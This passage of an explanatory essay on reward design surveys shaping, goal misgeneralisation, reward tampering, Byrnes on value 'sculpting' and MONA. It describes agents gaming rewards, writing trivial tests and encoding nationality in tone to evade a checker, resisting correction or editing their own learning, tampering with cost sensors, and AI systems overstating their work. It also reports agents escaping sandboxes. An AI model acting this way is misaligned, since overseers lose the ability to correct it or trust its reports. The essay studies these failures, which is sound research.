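= −Φ(s₀) + [γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

= −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The proof requires γ to be below 1 and Φ to stay within fixed limits, so that the last uncancelled term shrinks to zero. If the task has a definite end, Φ must be zero there.

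Suppose the delivery robot is two blocks from its customer. Delivery gives a reward of 3 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One designer adds a bonus of 1 for every block the robot gets closer. Another uses potential-based shaping, with the potential Φ equal to minus the number of blocks left.

| Behaviour | Delivery reward only | With 1 per block closer | With potential-based shaping |
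|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

The robot gets more total reward by never delivering under the simple bonus. Potential-based shaping raises the totals for delivering and for never delivering by exactly 2, which is −Φ at the start, so delivering remains better.

Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but uses Φ to set its initial action values. The potential therefore works like a first guess at the value function, which experience later corrects. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on the learner's initial action values and on the task reward. Adding a constant b to Φ can make shaping more effective, even though the differences in Φ between states stay the same. It changes every bonus by (γ − 1)b, which affects how an action the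 agent has tried compares with one it hasn't.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has nevertheless used simpler bonuses without this guarantee. These bonuses may work because the robot never discovers how to exploit them, or because the designers adjust them when it does.

### What a drive must do instead

The theorem also means that a built-in cost in this form cannot change what an ideal agent does. Suppose designers express pain as a potential, with Φ = −50 while the robot is touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. When the robot hits the obstacle, it receives 0.9 × (−50) = −45. When it pulls away one step later, it receives 50, which is worth 45 after discounting. The two cancel, so the potential gives an ideal agent no reason to avoid the bump. An ordinary cost of 50 for each bump does not cancel, because the robot receives nothing for pulling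 away.

Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward is the body's distance from its set points before an outcome minus its distance afterwards. This is close to potential-based shaping, which has no effect on an ideal agent's choices. It would be exactly that if the second distance were multiplied by the discount factor γ.

Ackley and Littman's reward is also the difference between two evaluations, without discounting. Over a lifetime, these differences add up to the last evaluation minus the first, so for an agent that maximized the total, only the last evaluation would matter. The evaluation network was useful because their agents learned from each change separately. It worked more like an inherited value function than a reward for eating, because it could steer an agent towards food before the agent had eaten anything.

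### The optimal reward problem

Real agents are not ideal, so a reward can improve their behaviour even if it would make an ideal agent behave worse. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2010, turn the choice of reward into a search problem. The designer has a measure F, called the fitness, which scores an agent's whole history h. The agent never sees F and learns from an internal reward r. The designer wants the reward

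r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

where the average covers all the environments in which the agent might live. There are two searches, one inside the other. During its life, the agent looks for behaviour that earns a high r. Across many lives, the designer looks for an r that produces a high F. The candidates include a reward that simply copies F, so the best internal reward can never do worse than this copy. It can do better if the agent has limitations.

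Singh and colleagues' first experiment used a grid of 36 squares with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened the box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. They tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open. The table compares the best one for agents that lived 10,000 steps with the best one that rewarded only eating.

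| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating only |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.005 |

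The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes, while those rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Waiting took 10 steps on average, and walking to the other box usually took fewer.

In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward still favoured opening them, so by the time food appeared, the agent had learned where they were and how to reach them. This early practice resembles childhood play. Potential-based shaping would be less reliable here because its influence fades as the agent learns, so the agent might stop opening boxes before the food arrived.

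The small negative rewards also affected learning. The agent's initial action values were close to zero, so a slightly negative reward for being hungry made untried actions look better than familiar ones and led the agent to explore. Agents did much worse when they were rewarded for eating and received exactly zero at other times. The search had therefore partly tuned the reward to this particular learning algorithm, and the same values might not suit a different one.

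In the second experiment, a worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent could see it only when they were on the same square. After the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned with a learned world model but did not remember which corridors it had already checked. Its reward could combine a reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since it had last taken the same action in the same place.

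| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. With the bonus, it checked the corridors systematically, although its model was still just as wrong.

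### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea on several kinds of limitation. In one experiment, the agent could see the worm, which could be up to eight steps away, but could plan only a set number of steps ahead. With no planning, every agent moved at random and the choice of reward made no difference. With eight steps of planning, the designer's reward was the best possible. Between these extremes, the best internal reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

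The table shows worms eaten per 1,000 steps in three other experiments. The benchmark in the last column is an agent that remembers where it has looked (first row) or an approximation of the best possible agent (other rows).

| Limitation | Random movement | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm or remember its search | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
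| Cannot tell two dark squares apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Misunderstands a fan that blows it away from the worm | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the second row, a dark room lay between the agent and the worm. The agent's model treated the room's two squares as one place, so the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward put a large negative weight on the model's recent prediction errors, which made the agent take the long way round. Many curiosity systems reward such errors instead. A small bonus for unfamiliar actions kept the agent exploring while its model was still poor.

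These rewards also transferred between environments. The best reward for the dark room scored 78.2 with the fan, close to the 80.6 scored by the reward chosen for the fan. A version with rounded weights scored 89.6 in the dark room and 80.1 with the fan. But the two environments were very similar, and taking the long way round was a good choice in both.

Another experiment used a standard test in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. The designer's reward was −1 per step until the arm succeeded. The best internal reward was the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it helped at every setting except the one where the value function was too coarse to use it. However, the line was at a height of 0.5, and the task ended when the tip crossed it. An agent able to hold the tip at 0.4 would receive 0.3 at every step and would have no reason to finish.

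Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from an internal reward that differs from the designer's. If so, the best fixed reward for a limited agent may stop being the best when the agent improves. They searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so their results do not show how a reward chosen for a weaker planner performs with a better one.

Suppose the robot has the simple bonus of 1 per block closer and plans without a critic. If it looks one or two steps ahead, it moves closer and then delivers the parcel, as its designers want. If it plans better, by looking three steps ahead, it never delivers, even though the reward and the world are the same. Delivering from the last block earns 1 + 3 = 4, while going back a block, returning and then delivering earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.14. So the robot goes back, and it makes the same choice every time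 it returns to the last block.

### Learning the reward by gradient

Trying 54,000 reward functions is possible on a small grid, but a reward computed by a neural network can have thousands of weights. A program can adjust them by working out how each weight affects the designer's measure through the agent's learning. If θ stands for the agent's policy and η for the weights of its reward, one learning step changes the policy to

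θ' = θ + α × (slope of the internal reward total with respect to θ)

where α is the learning rate. The new policy depends on η, so the program can calculate the slope of the designer's measure at θ' with respect to η and move η in that direction. For example, if a slightly higher weight on curiosity makes the delivery robot explore more side streets after its next learning step, and this exploration saves time, the program raises the weight.

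This is much faster than trying out whole lifetimes, but tracing the effect through many learning steps takes a lot of memory and computation. If the program traces only a few steps, it will miss benefits that come later. Opening empty boxes would look like a waste of time, because the food arrives thousands of steps afterwards. Designers who want a fixed reward also have to stop adjusting η before the agent starts work. Otherwise, the reward becomes another learned function, and any fault in the designers' measure can keep changing it.

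### Mistaking means for ends

All these searches need a measure of success, but designers often cannot write one. They can count parcels or worms, but they have no formula for a helpful conversation. Developers therefore often infer a reward from people's choices, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Marklund and colleagues show that common methods can confuse what people want with what they think will help them get it. For example, Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she likes vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook more of them, even though she might prefer a healthier ice cream.

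In the standard method, people see two short sequences of behaviour and choose the better one. The method assumes that the probability of choosing a sequence depends on the rewards within it. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, so their choice depends on those rewards plus the value V of the final state. If each sequence is a single step from the same state, the starting state's reward cancels out, leaving only the difference in V between the two next states. The method treats this as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind, covering all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. With longer sequences, it becomes a mixture of reward and value.

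They define the degree of confusion, β, by writing the learned reward as

(1 − β) × true reward + β × V

apart from its scale and an added constant. To show how little confusion is enough to cause harm, they use an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it has a small chance ε of moving on at each step. It then reaches a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. From there it can either stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

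With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The table shows the reward the agent would learn with β = 0.03 when the common state's value is set to zero.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

Under the learned reward, which looks almost right, the agent can now earn 1.94 per step by staying on the stepping stone forever, compared with 1.00 per step for going round the cycle. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 has this effect.

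Marklund and colleagues think two conditions make an environment vulnerable. The agent can reach high-reward states only rarely, and it can often visit another state that has a high value but a reward well below average. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for most real cases.

Some evidence comes from Atari games, on which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents using learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top indefinitely instead of going on. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent would have received no further reward.

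Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A reward function inferred from their sessions might assign value to the short periods of resistance in themselves. The AI would then get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by curing the patient, who would stop coming. Similarly, if people want to switch an agent off and the learned reward function assigns value to steps towards shutdown, the agent could have a reason to keep taking such steps without ever completing the process.

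The best reward function in the box experiment also gave the agent reward for opening boxes, a means to eating, and this helped. The benefit depended on the balance between the reward values. Singh and colleagues found other reward functions that kept both boxes open even more of the time, but agents with those functions did not take the time to eat.

Using values to guide an agent is harmless if the designers add them in the right form. With V as the potential in the shaping formula, an agent that stays on the stepping stone gets no lasting benefit from the stone's high value, because the value is the same before and after each step. Its average reward there remains −1. But the form has to be exact. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents did badly when a learned reward only approximated it.

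The double counting in LeCun's cost formula is the same mistake. If the critic predicts all later costs, adding its forecast at every predicted state amounts to setting β = 0.5.

Developers who infer a reward from people could use a model of choice that includes V and try to estimate the reward and the value separately, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two perfectly. Developers could also ask people to compare complete episodes, because nothing is left to anticipate once an episode has ended. That is practical for a short game, but for the therapist it would mean comparing entire courses of treatment, including what happened to the patients afterwards.

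## When the learned value departs from the fixed cost

The agent that stayed on the stepping stone had a slightly wrong reward. An agent can do just as badly with a correct, fixed cost function, because the cost function does not choose actions by itself. Beyond the last planned step, a plan's score depends on the critic, which learned from situations the agent has already been in. In a new situation, the agent can therefore pursue something other than what its cost function specifies.

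### A correction that comes too late

Suppose the delivery robot trained its critic over a summer. The robot's fixed cost is 1 for each minute and 500 for falling into water, without discounting. In summer, flat, open ground always meant a quick trip, so the critic predicts low costs from such ground. In January, thin ice and snow cover the canal. The robot plans one step ahead. It can roll onto the ice or turn towards the bridge, and either step costs 1. The critic predicts a further cost of 3 after rolling onto the ice and 8 after turning towards the bridge. The totals are 4 and 9, so the robot rolls onto the ice and falls through.

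At that point the fixed cost returns 500, as the designers intended. With a learning rate of 0.2, the critic's estimate for the ice rises from 3 to 3 + 0.2 × (500 − 3) = 102.4. This is high enough to make the robot choose the bridge, but the robot is already at the bottom of the canal. Unlike the cart's critic, which went stale because its designers had changed the cost, the robot's critic went stale because the world changed while the cost stayed the same.

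Looking two steps ahead would have saved the robot if its world model had predicted that the ice would break. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes agents that lack even this protection because they learn about their reward function only from the rewards they receive.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes applies the same reasoning to acts with much larger consequences. An inventive agent will devise plans unlike anything in its training, and its critic has to score them before the agent has received any reward for them. If the plan is to copy itself onto outside computers or edit its own reward function, updating the critic afterwards is too late. In the comments on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, he remarks that it would be no consolation if an AI felt awful after wiping out humanity.

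His main example of a value function overruling a reward function is people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but people choose between plans, and the learned value function scores the plan of taking the drug as bad. Some people go further and in effect edit their reward function to agree with their values. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. This is sensible from their own point of view, but if an AI agent did the same, the programmer who wrote its reward function would lose control of what it pursues.

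The addiction example is ambiguous. A value function is supposed to forecast total reward, and addiction brings years of misery, so even a perfectly accurate forecast might be low. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) gives another example that avoids this problem. Someone in the middle of a long disarmament project turns down a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that would leave them blissfully at peace with the world as it is. The bliss might bring more reward than the project will, but they judge the offer by what they want now, and accepting it would end the project.

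### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this failure experimentally in artificial agents, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Goal misgeneralisation* means an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained agents on video games with a correct reward, then changed one feature of each game.

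| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin is anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
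| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the coin gave a reward of 10 and nothing else gave any. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles in the test levels, so it had not lost its ability to play. In the last game, only opening a chest earned a reward, and half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes even tried to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. The gem case is different because neither object was quite what the agent had trained on. It shows that designers may not know which feature of a goal an agent has learned to follow until the features appear separately.

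Langosco and colleagues also distinguished this failure from plain incompetence with a calculation on a small grid. They compared two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for some square or that it was following a fixed routine. The probability that it was heading for a square was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

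They then examined the CoinRun agent's critic, using 950 images from different stages of a level. It gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. In training, the coin had always been beside the end wall, so a critic that responded to the wall predicted the reward as well as one that responded to the coin.

The reward was for the coin, but the critic's value estimate was highest just before the end wall, and the actor had learned to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and walked through every time, rather than stopping where the critic's estimate was highest.

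These agents did not plan. Their critic helped train the actor, which then chose the moves alone. A planner guided by the same critic would probably stop at the wall instead of walking through it, but it would still ignore a coin beyond its planning horizon. If it also had the game's reward function built in, it could score any coin that its world model predicted it would reach within the plan. A fixed cost therefore corrects the critic's mistakes only within the planning horizon.

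More varied training helps a lot. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them wherever they appeared. But the maze agent kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. Designers also can only vary a feature if they suspect the agent might rely on it.

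*CoinRun* (2023) tried a method that needs no new rewards. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward. It learned to pursue the coin, and turned back for it in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. This result is promising, but it comes from one game with two candidate goals, and a robot in a city would have many more.

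### When the critic fits the cost too well

Further training removes errors like these by bringing the critic's predictions closer to the fixed cost, but the critic then also learns any mistakes the designers made in that cost. Suppose the robot's collision drive counts only contacts on its front bumper because the designers forgot the back. At first, the critic has seen only frontal collisions, so it predicts a high cost near people in any direction. This overestimates the fixed cost of hitting someone behind the robot, but it protects pedestrians. After enough trips, the critic learns that reversing into someone adds no cost, which makes its predictions more accurate but the robot more dangerous.

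Byrnes regards this as the normal direction of learning, because every update makes the value function a better predictor of the reward function, and so makes the agent better at exploiting the reward function's flaws. Language models may show a mild version of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger or harder tasks. Training that rewards work for looking good could produce this behaviour. But language models are not planners with a separate critic, so they are only indirect evidence about agents like LeCun's.

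An agent may also be able to alter the cost signal itself. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. They cite a 1954 experiment as an extreme case of the first kind. Rats that could press a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep.

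### The future signal and the present cost function

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward function depends on which total it tries to maximise. Let θₜ stand for the reward function's settings at time t. A standard reinforcement learning agent, now at time 0, maximises the signal it will receive:

R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + …

Alternatively, it can judge all future states by the function it has now:

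R(s₁; θ₀) + R(s₂; θ₀) + R(s₃; θ₀) + …

Suppose a crowd blocks the delivery robot. Going around adds 4 minutes, each with a cost of 1, while pushing through causes two collisions, each with a cost of 50. The robot could also spend a minute unplugging its collision drive before pushing through.

| Plan | Cost by the future signal | Cost by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Go round | 4 | 4 |
| Push through | 100 | 100 |
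| Unplug the drive, then push through | 1 | 101 |

A robot that minimises the future signal unplugs the drive, whereas one that uses its present cost function leaves the drive plugged in and goes round, because it still counts the collisions that an unplugged drive would not register.

The second approach gets complicated when the present reward function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid where the agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The agent's reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks instead. A user corrects the mistake if the agent visits them, and the agent can also change the function's settings by stepping on certain squares. They worked out what an ideal agent of each type would do.

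| How the agent judges the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the future signal | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
| By the present function, allowing for how later changes would alter its own actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the present function, planning as if it would never change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| By the intended function, with the user's correction as evidence of what that is | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

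The agent in the second row avoids the user because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. It would resist both accidental damage to a good intrinsic cost and repair of a bad one. The agent in the third row has no reason to interfere with either kind of change, provided that its reward function has no direct effect on the world. But if other people could inspect the function and would cooperate only with agents whose function they liked, this agent might have a reason to change it.

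LeCun's planner applies its present intrinsic cost to each predicted state, as in the second formula, but his critic learns from stored energies, which are signals the agent has received. If the collision drive came loose in a crowd, the memory would record collisions with an energy of 0, and the critic could learn to predict low costs whenever the drive is loose. Making the intrinsic cost immutable in hardware would prevent this.

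The robot can still tamper with the cost function's inputs, even if the function is immutable and the designers use the second formula. If the robot tapes over its bumper, its world model correctly predicts that the bumper will register nothing, and the unchanged cost function returns 0 for every collision. The designers would have to base the cost on predicted contact with people instead of the bumper's reading, and the robot would then need to predict that contact accurately.

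An agent that could tamper may still not want to, because its critic might never assign any value to the signal. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that sweets are rewarding, and later learns that certain brain signals accompany the reward. Temporal-difference learning changes a value only when there is a prediction error, and the sweets already predict the reward, so the brain signals gain no value. Byrnes expects many agents to end up like most people, with some desire for reward among other desires. The rats' case was different, probably because nothing else had led them to expect the reward that each press brought.

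### Too little sculpting or too much

Byrnes calls updating an agent's values "sculpting" its desires, and the dilemma is when to stop. With too much sculpting, the agent exploits the flaws in its reward function. If the designers stop the updates early, the agent keeps whatever values it happens to have. A robot that fell over outside a school the day before the updates stopped might avoid schools permanently. The agent also has to extend its old values to concepts it learns later, and nothing in its reward history determines how. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* rejects a single stopping point as too crude and suggests pausing updates only in certain situations, but Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution.

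An agent that understands how it is trained might also stop the sculpting on its own. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he never acquires a desire for them, and an AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change its values, or edit its own code to set its learning rate to zero. Whether this is good depends on the values it is protecting. Byrnes thinks that agents with goals for the distant future will resist changes to those goals by default, since a changed agent would no longer work towards them. He considers this a strong tendency but not a certainty, because people often welcome changes in their desires as they age.

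An agent can have both problems at once, so there may not be a right amount of training somewhere in the middle, as the image of sculpting would suggest. The robot's critic could have learned about the unprotected rear bumper on familiar busy streets and still be wrong about ice. More training would make the first problem worse, and less would not fix the second.

### Setting the critic's values by hand

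If the critic's values decide what an agent does, designers could try to set them directly, as Seth Herd proposes in *Human preferences as RL critic values*. They would prompt a trained system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, then strengthen every connection to the critic from the parts of the network that became active. Byrnes's version also switches off later updates, or alters them so that the chosen value can't fade and no other can rival it. He also suggests finding the agent's concept of its own reward signal and locking that concept's value at neutral, to discourage tampering.

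The advantage is that the designers can wait until the agent understands the world well, then choose among the concepts it already has. They don't have to express human flourishing as a formula or hope that rewards will lead the critic to it.

But the active parts of a network may not correspond to one concept. Suppose the critic adds up weighted inputs, with higher totals better, and the designers set the weights on the inputs for a person and a smile to 10 each. Thinking of a happy customer activates the person input at 0.9 and the smile input at 0.8.

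| What the robot predicts | Person | Smile | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smiling customer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 17 |
| A poster of a smiling face | 0.7 | 0.9 | 16 |
| A contented customer who isn't smiling | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |

The robot would now put up a poster instead of serving a customer who is content but not smiling. Designers could correct this particular mistake by also giving the critic an input that distinguishes people from pictures, if the network has one.

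In a similar case, discussed in the comments on his plan, Byrnes argues that an agent would not deceive itself into thinking it had succeeded. If someone threatened to blow up the moon, a person who values it would not decide that "the moon" means a paper circle on the ceiling, because they would judge that plan by their present values. A reader replies that if the person's concept of the moon covers only a white disc overhead, the paper circle satisfies it, and the same present values would lead them to reject any correction. Byrnes accepts that an AI built to his plan could fail in this way, by learning the wrong value and then keeping it.

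Herd acknowledges that his method also leaves open what people should ask for, and that an agent's values and representations may shift afterwards, much as changing encoders can alter a fixed pain function. He bases his argument on studies of reward learning in animals and people, not on a test in an AI system. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the approach since publishing his plan in 2023. The approach is an extreme form of too little sculpting, because once the updates stop, the fixed cost can no longer correct the critic.

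### Approval in place of a forecast

Another remedy stops the agent from learning a long-run forecast from results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method replaces the value term in the one-step rule, so the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

r(s,a) + A(s,a)

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not base A on what actually happened after the action.

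MONA is meant to prevent exploits that take several steps, where an early action brings little reward itself but makes a later reward possible. In ordinary training, the later reward raises the value of the early action. With MONA, the early action gets no credit unless the overseer can see why it is useful, so the overseer doesn't need to recognise the exploit. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by preparing to mislead them later.

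Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The test score measured whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, its test used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on tests that neither model had written. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

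In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The correct answer in the invented data always matched nationality, and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged roughly that. With ordinary training, the model scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary. For one Welsh applicant, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it stressed how little money she had left.

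Another model checked the summaries for references to nationality and found almost none from either method. Its penalty for mentioning nationality may not be the reason, because in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such references, and the model being trained still left them out. The researchers suspect that this model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

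The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. It was supposed to push in one box, after which the camera would end the game, but it could push in both if it first blocked the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the released data and reported that agents with ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also worked when training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, so it can remove an exploit that the agent has already learned.

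The 99.9% figure depended on exact approvals, which the researchers computed from a policy that already solved the task. Heath replaced them with approvals from trained classifiers. The best version never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so this result is weak evidence of what learned approvals could achieve with full training.

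The ban on using outcomes proved essential. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in its tone again, because this led the frozen model to the rewarded answer. This result rules out some convenient ways to automate approvals.

MONA limits performance because the agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval. The method can still improve on its overseer to some extent. If the approvals equal the true value of following an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as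 the expert. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm.

MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It does little about goal misgeneralisation either, because the agent still has to generalise from the approvals it received in training. In CoinRun, an overseer who approved of moves towards the coin would have approved of moving right, since the coin was always at the right end of the level. An agent trained on those approvals could run past the coin, as the original agent did.

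## Writing concern for people into a fixed cost

MONA needs an overseer to judge every step. For an agent to treat people well when nobody is judging it, concern for people has to be part of what it pursues. LeCun proposes to write that concern into the intrinsic cost. This is harder than writing a drive to avoid collisions, because a contact sensor can detect a bump but no sensor detects whether someone is happy, frightened or deceived.

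### LeCun's social drives and Hinton's maternal instincts

LeCun's 2022 paper describes the social drives briefly. The agent would find human company and praise pleasant, and people's pain unpleasant, which he compares to empathy in social animals. Its cost would also fall when it perceived joy in people nearby.

LeCun returned to the idea in August 2025, in a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He argued that designers should "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that the systems can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails, the two most important being submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of the simpler rules he would add, such as not running people over and not swinging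 an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares all of these to animal instincts. Evolution hardwired parents to care for their young, and as a side effect, humans and many other species also protect helpless animals they might otherwise eat.

That side effect is only partly reassuring, because nobody chose where the kindness would spread. A built-in drive can extend kindness well beyond its original target, but a drive to care for people could also extend to dolls, or fail to extend to people who look unlike those in the training data.

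LeCun was replying to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. Hinton had told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep AI permanently subservient would not work. He suggested giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that "they really care about people" even after they become much smarter than us (quoted in eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*). His model was the way a baby guides its more intelligent mother.

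LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, but the two differ on submission, because a mother cares for her baby without obeying it. Suppose a customer tells the delivery robot to take a bottle of whisky to a neighbour who has just come out of hospital for alcohol poisoning. A submissive robot would deliver the bottle, while an empathetic one would refuse. If both guardrails are terms in a sum, their weights determine what the robot does, but if both are hard constraints, it may have no acceptable plan.

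### Why LeCun expects engineering to suffice

LeCun thinks engineers will work out such details as they go. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023), he compares worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects "a process of iterative refinement", in which mistakes may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity. He made a similar case in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). He said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that AI advances too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. He also argues that people confuse intelligence with dominance, and points out in The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*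 that even among humans, the smartest do not dominate.

Recent incidents have not changed LeCun's mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, acting without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable". He blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

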